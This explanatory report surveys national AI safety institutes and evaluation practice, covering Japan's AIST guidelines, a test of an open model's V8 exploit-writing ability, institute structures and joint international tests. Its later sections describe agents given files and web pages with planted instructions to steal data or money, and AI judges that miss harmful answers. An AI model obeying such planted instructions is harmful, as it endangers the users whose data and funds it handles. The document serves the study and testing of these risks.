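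Under the guideline, a developer first works out what the machine learning part has to do within the whole product, then chooses the levels of safety, performance and fairness that this part must reach. Those levels determine how strict the requirements are for each internal property. The developer then works to meet the requirements and gathers evidence that the product does so. The guideline isn't binding and applies only to companies that choose to adopt it.

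### A camera beside a cutting machine

Suppose a company makes a camera that stops a cutting machine when someone comes within two metres. If a physical barrier also protects the workers, the camera needs only a fairly low safety level, because failing to detect someone would rarely lead to an injury. If the camera is the only protection, it needs a much higher level, and the company might decide to add a barrier instead.

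For this product, safety means not missing a person, performance means not stopping the machine for a shadow or a trolley, and fairness means detecting people equally well regardless of height, skin colour or wheelchair use. A more sensitive camera will miss fewer people but stop the machine needlessly more often. If these stops become too annoying, somebody may switch the camera off, so poor performance can also make the product unsafe.

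The table applies AIST's nine internal properties to this invented camera.

| Internal property | Question about the camera | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis of the problem | What could make a person hard to see? | A list of lighting, postures, clothing and obstacles |
| Coverage of distinct cases | Which combinations must the camera handle? | A list of cases, such as kneeling in poor light |
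| Coverage of the data | Are there enough pictures of each case? | A count for every case |
| Uniformity of the data | Do the pictures as a whole resemble the factory? | A comparison with ordinary factory footage |
| Adequacy of the data | Are the labels on the pictures correct? | A second person's check of a sample |
| Correctness of the model | Does it find the people in the test pictures? | The share of people missed in each case |
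| Stability of the model | Does it still work with dust on the lens? | Tests with slightly altered pictures |
| Reliability of the software | What happens if the program crashes? | A test showing that the machine stops |
| Upkeep in operation | Does it still work after the factory changes? | Regular checks and a record of near misses |

Splitting the data into cases can reveal faults that don't show up in an average. If kneeling workers appear in 1 per cent of the test pictures, a camera could miss all of them and still be right 99 per cent of the time. The company could collect more pictures of kneeling workers, but the data would then be less like the real factory, where people seldom kneel, and the camera might start to mistake boxes for people. A developer has to balance coverage (having enough examples of each case) against uniformity (matching how often each case really occurs), and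 a high safety level is a reason to favour coverage.

The safety level also affects the cost. Three kinds of lighting, four postures and three types of clothing make 36 cases. To be 95 per cent confident that the camera misses fewer than one person in a thousand, the company would need about 3,000 separate approaches without a miss. Testing all 36 cases to this level would take 108,000 approaches. A company that saw this figure early might well decide that a barrier was cheaper.

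The guideline divides development into a trial phase, a main development phase and a period of operation. During the trial, the company might film the machine for a few weeks and find that steam sometimes hides people. In the main phase, it would train the model, keep the results for each case and then test the whole machine. After installation, it would watch for changes, such as new uniforms the same colour as the floor, and retrain and retest the camera when needed.

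The guideline also advises clients and contractors on how to divide these tasks. This is useful when one firm builds the machine, another trains the model and a third runs the factory. For example, the factory's operators might know that the night shift works in poor light, but only the model's developers would know that the training data contains no pictures taken at night.

The method depends on somebody listing the right situations at the start. If nobody thinks of steam, the company could produce good evidence for all nine properties and still sell a dangerous camera. Listing the situations is feasible for a camera with one job, but much harder for a general chatbot, which people may ask about anything.

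### From cameras to generative AI

Oiwa says that ChatGPT made AI mysterious again. He estimates that an international safety standard for software came about 30 years after software engineering began, and that the same process took about 12 years for deep learning, the technique behind modern image recognition. AIST had only two or three years for generative AI, starting work in 2023 and publishing a separate guideline in 2025.

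AIST then led a national AI safety project from April 2025 to March 2026. The New Energy and Industrial Technology Development Organization (NEDO), a government agency that funds industrial research, paid for it. In May 2026, AIST and NEDO released the results with the University of the Ryukyus and two companies, Citadel AI and Corpy, as PR Times' *An AI Safety Foundation to Support Safe Collaboration Between Humans and AI* (2026) reports.

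The main result was AIST's guideline for multimodal AI, here meaning systems that take in pictures and text and mostly answer in text. The guideline adds a quality that the older one didn't need, the ability to match things across different kinds of data. If a worker sends a photograph and asks about "the valve on the left", the system has to connect those words to the right valve. AIST divides this ability into four levels. A developer decides which level the product needs, and the guideline sets out what to do at each stage to reach it. The guideline includes three worked examples: captioning pictures, judging from photographs how badly a structure has deteriorated, and moderating social media posts.

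AIST and the University of the Ryukyus studied what should happen when a doctor and an AI system disagree about a medical image. They discussed with doctors what extra information the system should show and how to reconcile the two judgements. They also found that people with the final say may misjudge how accurate the AI is, and that this affects how they use it. This suggests that giving a human the final decision, as companies often promise to do, is a weak safeguard unless the human can tell when the system is likely to be wrong.

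AIST also built a test for AI that monitors people in homes and care facilities. Developers can't easily collect recordings of old people falling, for privacy and safety reasons, so AIST recorded movements in a mock home and added falls and stumbles by computer simulation. This is a good task for a public institute because a company would struggle to justify building such a facility for one product. The test still needs to be checked against real falls, since simulated ones may be easier to recognise.

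The two companies worked on turning principles into routine workplace procedures. Citadel AI interviewed more than 20 companies and then wrote a practical guide. It also built a chatbot that answers foreign residents' questions about official procedures and shows its sources. Corpy wrote a procedure for testing generative AI under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, and tried it on a customer support system. The project was not meant to show that any particular AI system was ready for use.

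### The safety institute's guides and test tool

The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Guide to Evaluation Perspectives on AI Safety* (2025) is for the managers who develop or supply AI systems and the executives above them. It lists ten subjects for them to examine: harmful output, misinformation, fairness, risky or unintended uses, privacy, security, explainability, robustness, data quality and whether anyone can verify how the system works. It gives sample questions for each, such as whether the system can still avoid a harmful answer when a picture and a sentence are harmless separately but disturbing together.

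Under this guide, the managers responsible for a system are also its main evaluators, although they can bring in outside experts. The managers know the system best, but they have the same reasons to overlook its faults as any company that tests its own model.

The institute also publishes a red-teaming guide. Its 2025 revision documents a full exercise on a system that searches a set of documents before it answers. The example includes the imagined risks, the planned attacks and the final report, so a company with no red-teaming experience can follow it from start to finish.

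In September 2025 the institute also released a free test tool that puts 258 questions to an AI system and uses a second AI model to judge the answers. A person answers 92 more questions about matters such as how the company manages the system. The tool then produces a score for each of the ten subjects. There is no pass mark, because a system that gives medical advice needs to be safer than one that suggests film titles. The institute expects companies to use the scores mainly to compare a system before and after they change it.

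### Do companies use the guidance?

About ten companies, including NTT, Fujitsu, NEC and Microsoft, joined a task force that tried the tool and discussed it from October 2025 to March 2026. They told the institute that they didn't know how much testing was enough to justify a decision to customers or their own managers, according to the Japan AI Safety Institute's *AI Safety Evaluation Environment Task Force Report* (2026). They also found it expensive to keep detailed records and pointed out that the same question can get a different answer each time. Some participants had trouble persuading their companies to spend money on safety, because success means nothing happens.

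AIST's levels could help with the first complaint, since they link the amount of evidence to the harm a product could do. But the companies also complained that there were too many laws, standards and guides, and no clear account of how they fit together. Japan's division of work has probably made this worse. A company building a chatbot can now consult AIST's guideline on generative AI, the safety institute's two guides, Citadel AI's practical guide and Corpy's test procedure. A single page showing which document to use for each product might help more than a sixth document.

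Companies clearly take part in writing and discussing the guidance. More than 30 organisations have joined the safety institute's working groups on robotics, healthcare, data quality and conformity assessment. AIST runs a consortium for companies and a course on AI quality for just over 20 people at a time. But the participation figures from AIST and the safety institute don't show whether companies have changed their products, and companies also join to influence the rules or meet customers. A count of products whose developers followed the guideline, with examples of faults they found by doing so, would be better evidence.

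### Shared tests and a meeting with Korea

The safety institute is also helping developers and researchers build Japanese safety tests through the JAI-Trust project. About 60 people came to the project's first meeting in autumn 2025, and the project moved under the institute in the 2026 financial year. *JAI-Trust: A Project to Build Safety and Security Benchmarks for Japan's Generative AI* (Sekine, 2026) argues that a community should build the tests because it is difficult, or even insincere, for developers to grade their own models. Eight groups cover subjects such as bias, information leaks, jailbreaks and agents.

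On 8 and 9 October 2026, 30 researchers and engineers from the Japanese and Korean institutes held their first joint technical workshop. *Japanese and Korean AI Safety Bodies Hold First Joint Technical Meeting* (Akinai, 2026) reports that the Japanese side presented JAI-Trust and its trials in healthcare and robotics. The Korean side described its evaluations and its red-teaming of models that handle more than text. The detailed exercise in Japan's red-teaming guide involves only text, so the Japanese side could learn from this work. Both countries also need tests that suit their own languages and cultures.

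The institutes announced no joint test or timetable. A joint test could show them how much scores depend on the tester's software, as running the same test twice did in Korea's work with Singapore. Later that month, the Japanese institute reported a similar problem with one of its own tests.

### Testing a Chinese model for attack code

The institute's early testing was modest. In one experiment, described in its *AI Experiment Notes*, it asked three widely available models to look for security flaws in one program. The models reported 15, 13 and 13 flaws. The institute warned that it had run each model only once and that the first model had split similar flaws into separate entries.

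The institute's tests in October 2026 were more serious. On 2 October it reported that the ability to write advanced attack code had spread only to a limited extent among open-weight models. It had compared GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, with two of Anthropic's Claude models. But Z.ai had released GLM-5.3 in August, so the conclusion was already out of date. The institute tested GLM-5.3 and published the results on 30 October, as Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *Chinese Open Model GLM-5.3 More Than Doubles Its Predecessor's Attack-Code Ability* (2026) reports.

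The test has 41 tasks, each based on a known flaw in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs code from websites. The model writes attack code and submits it to a scoring tool, which runs it to see what it can do. A score of 16 on a task means the attacker could run any code they liked.

| Model | Average score, first settings | Average score, corrected settings | Tasks at the most advanced level |
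|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 0.61 | 8.34 | 8 |
| GLM-5.2 | 2.80 | 3.37 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.22 | Not retested | 1 |

At first, GLM-5.3 looked much weaker than the model it replaced. The testers read the records and found that it had not used the scoring tool on 32 of the 41 tasks. They changed three settings that controlled how the test handled the model's reasoning, and its average score rose almost fourteenfold. Anyone relying on the first result would have thought the model nearly harmless.

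The testers checked because the result was surprising. A wrong score that looked plausible might have gone unnoticed, so it would be safer to check in every test whether the model used the tools. The institute also changed all three settings at once and can't say which one mattered. Still, Z.ai had reported a score of about 8.7 for the same model, and the American center about 9.8. The center counted the best of three attempts at each task, while the Japanese testers allowed only one, so its higher figure isn't surprising. The comparison with Claude is less certain because the testers didn't repeat that model's test with the new settings.

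The test ran V8 on its own, without the browser's other defences, so it doesn't show that GLM-5.3 can break into a real computer through Chrome. The model may also have learned about these flaws from published fixes. The institute suggests that companies use such results, along with their usual information about security flaws, to decide which flaws to fix first. It hasn't tested whether this leads to better decisions.

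Running GLM-5.3 on all 41 tasks took about 74 hours, and the institute estimated the fee at only $679. The institute didn't need permission, because anyone can download the model. Closed frontier models are harder to access. The institute signed cooperation agreements with Anthropic in October 2025 and OpenAI in May 2026, but its summary of the OpenAI agreement describes exchanging views and sharing methods, which is far less than pre-deployment access.

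Outside cyber security, Japan's work on dangerous capabilities is at an earlier stage. AIST has built a database of harmful molecules for AI used in the life sciences, and a prototype that predicts whether a model's output would be harmful. This could help a developer block a dangerous answer, but it doesn't measure how much a model would help someone make a weapon. The safety institute plans to build its own testing facilities and use them to study the misuse of frontier models. This will require specialists in weapons as well as software, and companies willing to give them access to models before release.

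## Where should a national AI safety institute sit?

Japan put its AI safety institute in an agency for software and cyber security, Korea in an electronics institute, the United States in its measurement institute and Britain in a ministry. The choice affects how much an institute can pay, which secrets its staff can see and whether companies and other governments trust its results.

The table compares five possible hosts. The entries are judgements about the usual characteristics of each kind of host, some of which a government can change with money or a new law.

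| Host | Hiring freedom | Access to secrets | Standards authority | Distance from politics | Distance from industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministry (UK, Australia) | Low under ordinary civil service rules | High | Low | Low | Fairly high, unless ministers are courting AI companies |
| Metrology institute (United States) | Moderate | Moderate | High | Moderate | Moderate, as companies buy its services |
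| Applied research institute (Korea) | Moderate | Low | Moderate | Moderate | Low |
| University centre (Singapore) | High | Low | Low | High if its funding is secure | Moderate |
| Network of existing bodies (France) | None of its own | High if a security agency belongs | High if a metrology institute belongs | Depends on who leads it | Varies by member |

Some of these weaknesses are easier to fix than others. A university centre can work with a partner whose staff have security clearances, and a ministry can hire measurement experts. Political independence is harder to add later, because ministers would have to give up control to grant it.

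### France's network

France opened its National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security (INESIA) on 31 January 2025 without creating a new organisation. INESIA brings together four existing bodies: the cyber security agency ANSSI, the computer science institute Inria, the testing laboratory LNE, and PEReN, a unit in the economy ministry with expertise in digital regulation. Two government offices lead it, one responsible for national security and the other for business. Inria's *On the importance of a national AI strategy* (2025) explains that INESIA has no legal personality. It therefore can't employ anyone or sign a contract in its own name.

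This arrangement gave France experienced testers from the first day. LNE had worked on AI measurement for more than 15 years and carried out over 1,500 evaluations of language, image and robotics systems, according to LNE (2025). Few of those can have involved frontier models, which didn't exist for most of that time, but the staff already knew how to design a fair test.

INESIA also has a clearer user than most AI safety institutes, because it supports the regulator in applying the European Union's AI Act. It therefore has to supply test methods for requirements such as robustness, cyber security and transparency. These requirements apply to many ordinary AI systems, so frontier models get only part of its attention.

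The members could publish quickly in areas where they had already been working together. On 7 February 2025, a week after the launch, they presented a paper on the cyber risks facing AI systems. ANSSI lists Inria, LNE and PEReN among the co-signers, along with 19 international partners. Inria also announced a public ranking of language models on new French tests, including one with questions from the baccalauréat, the national school-leaving exam.

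New funding took longer. LNE and Inria agreed in May 2024 to set up an "AI Evaluation" programme. LaLIST's *Lancement du programme Évaluation de l’IA* (2026) reports that Inria launched a programme of that name in September 2026, with €13.5 million to study the safety and reliability of increasingly complex AI systems. INESIA was nearly 20 months old by then. Its structure may not have caused the delay, but a network that can't hold money itself has to wait for its members' funders.

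Before INESIA existed, Institut Montaigne's *Pour une autorité française de l'IA* proposed building a French institute in two stages. Existing bodies would first form an evaluation centre to prepare for an authority created by law. The authority would also help companies comply with the European rules. France has done something close to the first stage. At a 2026 hearing in the Assemblée nationale, INESIA's roadmap appeared in a list of state strategies beside those for space and cyber security. The government evidently takes it seriously, but the roadmap doesn't allow INESIA to hire staff.

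### Singapore's university centre

Singapore divides its AI safety institute's work between a university and a government agency. The Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University leads the technical work. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which promotes and regulates the digital economy, sets basic policy and deals with foreign institutes, according to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *About Us*. The centre's S$50 million grant began in October 2022, more than a year before the Bletchley summit, so Singapore already had a research centre to build on when other governments started founding institutes.

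Being based at a university gives the centre less independence from government and industry than one might expect. IMDA helps fund it, and IMDA's *Redefining AI safety* (2026) describes a wider system that also includes the digital ministry and the National Research Foundation. The centre is also meant to help companies develop products they can sell. A test result that damaged a promising Singaporean company could be awkward for both the centre and IMDA.

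Singapore has nevertheless published a lot for a small country, mostly by working with others. Besides testing for data leaks with Korea, it translated local safety tests with Japan's institute and worked with Canada's on whether AI judges grade answers consistently across languages. It has its own free testing tool, Moonshot. Its researchers also study whether people become emotionally dependent on AI or leave too much of their thinking to it. In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, it addressed what the whole field should study next.

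In 2026 Singapore also ran a red-teaming challenge with partners from countries including Brunei, Cambodia, India and Indonesia. IMDA's *SG AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge 2026 Key Observations* (2026) reports that AI applications still leak data and that attackers might find it easier to get past safeguards in some languages. These findings are preliminary, and IMDA promised a detailed report later in the year. Testing safeguards in those languages takes people who speak them, and Singapore can recruit such people through its neighbours more easily than an American company can.

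A university host also brings its own academic interests. The Digital Trust Centre's *Our Publications* lists 2026 papers on biometric authentication and on encryption for wireless services. Both fall within the centre's remit of trust in digital technology generally, but AI safety has to share the S$50 million with them.

### Canada's funding model

Canada set aside C$50 million for AI safety in April 2024 and announced its institute that November. The innovation ministry leads the institute. The National Research Council, the government research organisation that maintains Canada's measurement standards, runs projects that the government chooses. CIFAR, a research charity that also manages much of the national AI strategy, funds projects that scientists propose. *Government of Canada announces Canadian AI Safety Institute* (Brooks, 2024) describes this division of work.

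The CIFAR half started first. In June 2025 it announced ten one-year grants of C$100,000, each supporting up to two postdoctoral researchers (Brooks, *CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program*, 2025). Its awards for the whole year came to C$2.4 million (Davidson, *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada*, 2026). It then committed C$1 million to four Canadian projects in the British-led Alignment Project, each of which will receive up to C$165,000 a year (Brooks, *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*, 2026). One-year grants are a good way to try new ideas, but they are too short to fund five years of maintaining a test.

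The government half has been slower to publish. It has taken part in joint international tests, but its first blog post came out on 8 July 2026, 20 months after the launch, according to the Canadian AI Safety Institute's *Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* page. The post advises evaluators on what information to share about their tests. One reason for the delay may be that Canada founded the institute before deciding what it should do. An official told The Logic at the time that the government was still working out which risks to test for and whether to seek access to models before release. Unlike academics, a government tester can't start work until officials settle such questions.

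CIFAR's programme keeps in touch with industry through Canada's three national AI institutes, in Toronto, Montreal and Edmonton. Research Money's *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers* reports that the programme's results will generally be public and that it will choose research questions relevant to industry. Open publication is a good safeguard against hiding results, but it doesn't help when a question goes unstudied because companies weren't interested in it.

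### Australia's ministry branch

Australia announced its institute on 25 November 2025 and made it a branch of the Department of Industry, Science and Resources. The department's *Establishing the Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2026), a set of ministerial briefings released under freedom of information law, shows that the institute received A$29.8 million over four years and had to follow the usual public service procedures for hiring staff and buying computers, which officials expected to take several months. Its budget of about A$7.5 million a year is a small fraction of the British institute's. Public service rules on security and conflicts of interest also bind its staff, whereas a private evaluator has to write and enforce its own.

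Australia's AI Safety Institute has no legal powers. According to the briefings, it is not an enforcement body, although Information Age's *Australia to establish AI Safety Institute* reported at the announcement that it would ensure AI companies complied with Australian law. One of its four teams has the unusual job of tracking whether regulators and agencies act on the risks they are responsible for. Such a team could have helped Sandia's engineers when the armed services were slow to replace older nuclear weapons.

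Officials planned to start testing frontier models in-house by 30 April 2026. The institute's first publication, which appeared in August, did not test a model. It was a report that the ministry had commissioned from the Gradient Institute, an independent Australian research organisation. According to GovTech Review's *Government report explores risks and controls for AI agents* (2026), the report examines what can go wrong when AI agents from different organisations interact. It distinguishes between agents under a single organisation's control, agents whose owners share some rules, and agents that meet on the open internet. For each setting, it considers which safeguards exist, who could apply them and where nobody can, which is useful to a regulator.

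The Australian AI Safety Institute's *About us* page also lists contributions to joint international tests and agreements with frontier AI companies. The institute's technical partners include CSIRO, the national research organisation, and the Australian Signals Directorate, which handles electronic intelligence and cyber security. The institute will need their help to test new models, support regulators and influence how AI develops at home and abroad. A commentary from the ADM+S Centre, an Australian research centre on automated decisions, calls this "a significant remit". If one specialist costs A$250,000 a year, including computers and office space, the institute's budget would pay for about 30 people to do this work.

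### China's joint front

In China, several research bodies, many of them state-backed, present themselves abroad as a single counterpart to other countries' institutes, under the name China AI Safety and Development Association. Members include Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and the research is still done by the members themselves. In 2025, for example, the Shanghai laboratory worked with Concordia AI, a private organisation in Beijing, to publish a framework for managing the risks of frontier models, and tested models against it.

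The association gives foreign officials a point of contact, but they still have to find out which member can run a test or keep a promise. Singapore worked with Concordia AI for its 2026 red-teaming challenge.

### A new institute or an old laboratory?

A government that builds a separate institute hopes to gain speed, focus and the trust of companies. Its managers don't have to fit AI testing around an older organisation's other work. A company may also be more willing to show an unreleased model to a body that only tests AI than to one that also develops it. But an established laboratory already has skilled staff, secure buildings and test equipment, and is less likely to be closed after an election.

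The institutes' publications only weakly support the argument about speed. Britain's new team released its testing software, Inspect, about a year after it started. Korea's testers, inside an institute founded in 1976, had their first detailed results online after about 14 months. The British institute has published far more since then, but it also has a much bigger budget than the American center, which tested Chinese models in detail from inside an old measurement institute. With so few countries to compare, nobody can separate the effects of host and budget.

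Companies' trust doesn't depend much on the host either. They have let both the British institute and the American center test models before release, despite their different hosts. Korea's institute has agreements with the same companies but is still trying to secure access. Its host develops AI, but that may not be the reason, since Japan's institute develops no models and its agreement with OpenAI doesn't promise early access. The host probably matters less than the early political promise Britain had from the companies, or the American center's place in the government of the country where most of them are based.

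Placing an AI safety institute inside a long-established organization doesn't guarantee permanence. NIST has existed since 1901, yet its AI center has changed its name twice and lost two directors in a year. Britain's AI Security Institute, by contrast, outlasted the ministry that created it. But a long-established laboratory may keep employing its staff even if the government changes or ends their project.

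Staff and test sites are a much stronger reason to use established laboratories. A new institute would have needed years to acquire the knowledge that American nuclear weapons staff used to help Anthropic recognise dangerous questions. It also could not quickly match LNE's long experience of testing or the mock home at Japan's AIST, so it makes more sense to borrow these laboratories' staff and sites than to build them again.

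### How to divide the work

A workable arrangement is for the safety institute to deal with AI companies and decide what to test, while specialist laboratories supply expertise, facilities and measurement.

Suppose a government wants to know whether an AI agent could shut down a city's water supply. The safety institute would choose the question after talking to ministers and the water regulator. It would then negotiate with the AI company over which version of the model to test, how long to test it, which safeguards to switch off, and what the institute may publish. A single negotiator is better than several, because if a cyber agency, a university and an engineering laboratory each asked for the same model, the company could give access to whichever demanded least.

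The national cyber agency would explain which steps of such an attack are hard, so that the test wouldn't give a model credit for finding information that any attacker already has. An engineering laboratory would provide real pumps and control equipment, disconnected from the public supply. Britain's institute uses a simulated industrial network for this kind of test, but real equipment can fail in ways that nobody thought to simulate.

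A metrology institute would help decide how many times to run a test. Ten runs were too few to show whether the newer version of Claude Mythos Preview really performed better than the older one on one of Britain's simulated networks. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting an increase in success rate from 30 to 60 per cent, the testers would have needed about 40 runs of each version. That might have been too expensive, but it is better to know how many runs are needed before testing begins.

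The safety institute would run the model itself, so that the company's secrets stayed with one team. The laboratories would need to see only what the agent did to their equipment. The cyber agency could help the testers write a scoring guide without revealing its classified information, as the American nuclear staff did with their list of warning signs.

This arrangement also reduces paperwork. A safety institute with five partner laboratories needs five agreements, while six bodies that all deal directly with each other need 15. Partners' different rules on handling information already slow Japan's institute. Standard terms for secrecy, publication and staff clearances would help, but someone needs the authority to sign them. France already has most of the specialists it needs, and the simplest improvement to INESIA would be to give it a small staff and the legal power to make agreements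 for the group.

Small countries have the most to gain from relying on existing agencies for specialist work. Australia's institute could spend its limited budget on people who understand frontier models and can negotiate with their developers, and leave computer networks to the Signals Directorate and specialised science to CSIRO. Canada could similarly draw on the National Research Council's measurement experts, while CIFAR's researchers try out new kinds of tests.

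The laboratories will need dedicated funding for this work. A laboratory that depends on contracts will put paying customers ahead of unpaid work for the safety institute, and a new model may be on sale before the laboratory's equipment is free. The institute could pay an annual fee for a fixed number of days of laboratory time, available at short notice.

The partners should also agree in advance how to handle disagreements. If the engineers think an attack would have wrecked a real pump and the safety institute thinks the test was unrealistic, a single agreed summary might hide the dispute from the regulator. Each body could instead sign the part of the report it is competent to judge. If a laboratory sells services to the company whose model is being tested, the institute should use a different laboratory, abroad if necessary.

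## How does one laboratory's test become a result that others accept?

When two laboratories disagree about an AI model, a government needs to know whether the model behaved differently or the laboratories tested it differently. A test score becomes a measurement when the testers can state exactly what it represents and how far off it could be. If experts from many countries agree on the test method and publish it, it becomes a standard, and governments can start accepting results from each other's laboratories. Testers of physical products reached that point decades ago, but AI testers are still learning how to turn scores into measurements.

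### Repeatability and reproducibility

Repeatability is how closely results agree when one laboratory repeats a test in the same way, with the same staff and equipment, over a short time. Reproducibility is how closely different laboratories agree when they measure the same thing by the same method. A kitchen scale that always shows 504 grams for the same bag of flour has excellent repeatability, but if the neighbours' scale shows 490 grams for that bag, reproducibility is poor.

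The international standard ISO 5725 links the two through variance, a measure of spread. To estimate a variance, one squares each result's difference from the average, adds up the squares and divides by one less than the number of results. The relation is:

reproducibility variance = within-laboratory variance + between-laboratory variance

Suppose five laboratories each put 400 dangerous prompts to the same model and count how often it refuses.

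| Laboratory | Refusal rate (per cent) | Difference from the average of 83 | Difference squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 82 | −1 | 1 |
| B | 85 | +2 | 4 |
| C | 78 | −5 | 25 |
| D | 90 | +7 | 49 |
| E | 80 | −3 | 9 |

The squares add up to 88, and dividing by four gives a variance of 22 squared percentage points. Part of this variance is due to chance, because each laboratory used only a sample of the possible prompts. With a refusal rate of p and n prompts, chance contributes p(1 − p)/n. Here that is 0.83 × 0.17 ÷ 400, which is about 0.00035, or 3.5 squared percentage points. The other 18.5 come from differences in how the laboratories set up the test.

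Using more prompts would barely reduce the disagreement between laboratories. With 4,000 prompts per laboratory, the part of the variance due to chance would fall to 0.35, but the standard deviation (the square root of the variance, and roughly the typical distance from the average) would fall only from 4.7 to 4.3 points. If all five laboratories used the same 400 prompts, chance would explain even less of the disagreement, because an unusually easy set of prompts would raise every laboratory's score.

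Five results give only a rough estimate of the variance, which could plausibly be anywhere from 8 to 180. Even 8 is more than twice what chance explains. If the estimate is right, two laboratories testing the same model would differ by more than 13 points about one time in 20, and a company that wanted a good score could hire laboratory D.

To find the cause, the laboratories could exchange the model's answers. D counted 48 more refusals than C, perhaps because D counts an answer as a refusal if it opens with a warning, even when dangerous instructions follow. If C scores D's answers and also gets 90 per cent, the scoring isn't the problem, and the laboratories should compare how they ran the model, including the instructions it received before each prompt and the maximum length of its answers.

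### One model, three laboratories

Governments have already run tests of this kind through the international network of AI safety institutes, which held its first meeting in San Francisco in November 2024. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the United Kingdom became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

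In the first joint exercise, American, British and Singaporean testers ran the open-weight model Llama 3.1 405B on the same public tests. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) chose tests that were already too easy for the best models, because the aim was to compare the testers.

On a test of school mathematics problems, the American team measured the model's score at 96.4 per cent, the British team at 94.8 and the Singaporean team at 89.9. The teams shared their code and read through the model's answers together. They traced the differences to the limit on how much the model could write and to how their software picked out the final answer, which meant that a model could solve a problem and still get no credit. After corrections, the Singaporean team's figure rose to 96.2.

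The second test, on reading comprehension, included questions that the text didn't answer, to see whether the model would make something up. The scores were 82.7 for the United States, 77.5 for Singapore and 73.3 for Britain. Their variance is about 22 squared points, the same as in the invented example. The American and British teams each estimated their own uncertainty at less than half a point, so chance explains almost none of the variance.

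This time the scores differed because the Americans had asked the model to reason step by step and had spent longer improving their instructions, while the other two teams had used basic ones. No team had made a mistake. The American score is a better guide to what the model can do with expert help, and the British score may be closer to what a casual user would get. The teams concluded that testers should report the range of scores from different instructions. They also discussed writing down the method before a test begins, so that nobody can choose the most convenient version afterwards.

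### When the judge is part of the instrument

In the second exercise, the ten-language study by Vij and colleagues, Singapore ran the main tests and the other institutes checked the answers in languages they knew. Japan's team compared the AI judge's verdicts with those of human checkers on 400 answers from each of the two models.

| | Unacceptable answers according to humans | Number the AI judge caught |
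|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 81 | 41 |
| Model 2 | 30 | 11 |

The judge never rejected an answer that the humans accepted, which makes it useful for a first screening. But a laboratory that relied on it alone would have reported that about 10 per cent of Model 1's answers were unacceptable, when humans judged 20 per cent to be. Repeating the test with the same judge would probably have given a similar wrong figure, so good repeatability would not have revealed the error.

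The human verdicts weren't a perfect reference either. The Japanese checkers could see which model had written each answer and what the AI judge had decided, which may have influenced their verdicts. Korean checkers sometimes changed their minds when they saw the same answer again.

The correct verdict could also depend on national law. Canada's institute checked the Cantonese answers and found that one prompt, meant to test whether a model would help someone infringe copyright, involved T. S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land*. The poem's Canadian copyright had expired in 2016, so helping would not have been infringement in Canada. Two laboratories in different countries could score the same answer differently and both be right, so a shared method has to specify which country's law applies. It also has to specify details such as what to do when a model answers in the wrong language. In one of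 Japan's tests, 62 per cent of the answers to Japanese prompts were in English.

### Nine institutes test agents

Every member except the United States took part in the third exercise, in 2025. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the network's largest so far. In the half led by Singapore, the institutes gave two AI agents 156 tasks in each of nine languages to see whether the agents would commit fraud or leak sensitive information. Some tasks were openly malicious, while others were innocent but required the agent to read a file or web page containing hidden instructions to steal data or money.

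The agents passed 46 and 23 per cent of the tasks on average, but not every failure involved dangerous behaviour. An agent also failed an innocent task if it refused to help or couldn't use its tools, and about 30 per cent of the innocent tasks in English failed for technical reasons. Translation added more errors. If a translator changed a person's name in the task but not in the simulated database, the agent couldn't find that person.

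An agent could also seem safe because it was incompetent. In tests with an innocent user, both agents did better in Farsi than in English, even if someone else had planted malicious instructions. The Canadian team suspected that the agents were worse at following planted instructions in Farsi, and expected them to become less safe as their Farsi improved. A laboratory that reported only the pass rate would have concluded that the agents were safer in Farsi.

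This time, the institutes kept the AI judges' verdicts separate from the sheets the human checkers filled in. Humans and judges disagreed 15 to 41 per cent of the time, depending on the judge and the language. The judges treated a request to move money out of stolen accounts as harmless. France's team pointed out that the testers already knew which requests were malicious, and tried instructions that didn't require the judge to guess.

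The other half of the exercise dealt with cyber security. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) led it and ran the tests with Australia's institute and the European Commission's AI Office (European Commission, *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise*, 2025). The three agreed on a common set-up for 119 hacking tasks, gave two open-weight models ten attempts at each, and then changed one setting at a time.

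Most changes made little difference. Rewording the agent's instructions had no significant effect. Neither did removing one of its tools, because the agents found simple ways around the missing tool. Doubling the amount of text an agent could process, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens, produced almost no extra successes. That result may not apply to newer models, since UK AISI reported in 2026 that raising such limits changes how capable agents appear. A laboratory that keeps an old limit for consistency could underestimate a new model.

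According to the detailed results, Model E got worse at high temperatures, a setting that makes a model's output more random, while Model F hardly changed. The summary of key findings reverses the two models, so anyone who read only the summary would adjust the temperature for the wrong model. Small errors like this are a good reason to publish full results along with the conclusions.

The testers also found faults in the tasks. One task's instructions gave a file's name as "encrypt.txt" instead of "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. A keyword search found signs of problems with the test environment in 13 per cent of Model E's failed attempts and 40 per cent of Model F's. Many laboratories could run a faulty task and get the same misleading score. ISO 5725 therefore treats trueness, meaning how close results are on average to the correct value, as separate from agreement.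 Finding this kind of fault requires reading what the agent did, as the institutes did here.

### What the institutes have agreed

In February 2026, UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* listed eight points the network's members agreed on. They agreed, for example, that testers should publish enough about their methods for others to repeat the work, and should say how uncertain their results are. The members hadn't settled how much to reveal about tests of dangerous abilities, or whether everyone should use the same report template.

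They completed their first detailed guidance in time for a meeting in Seoul that July, as announced in UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The network's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (NAAIMES, 2026) is for outside evaluators who run existing automated tests.

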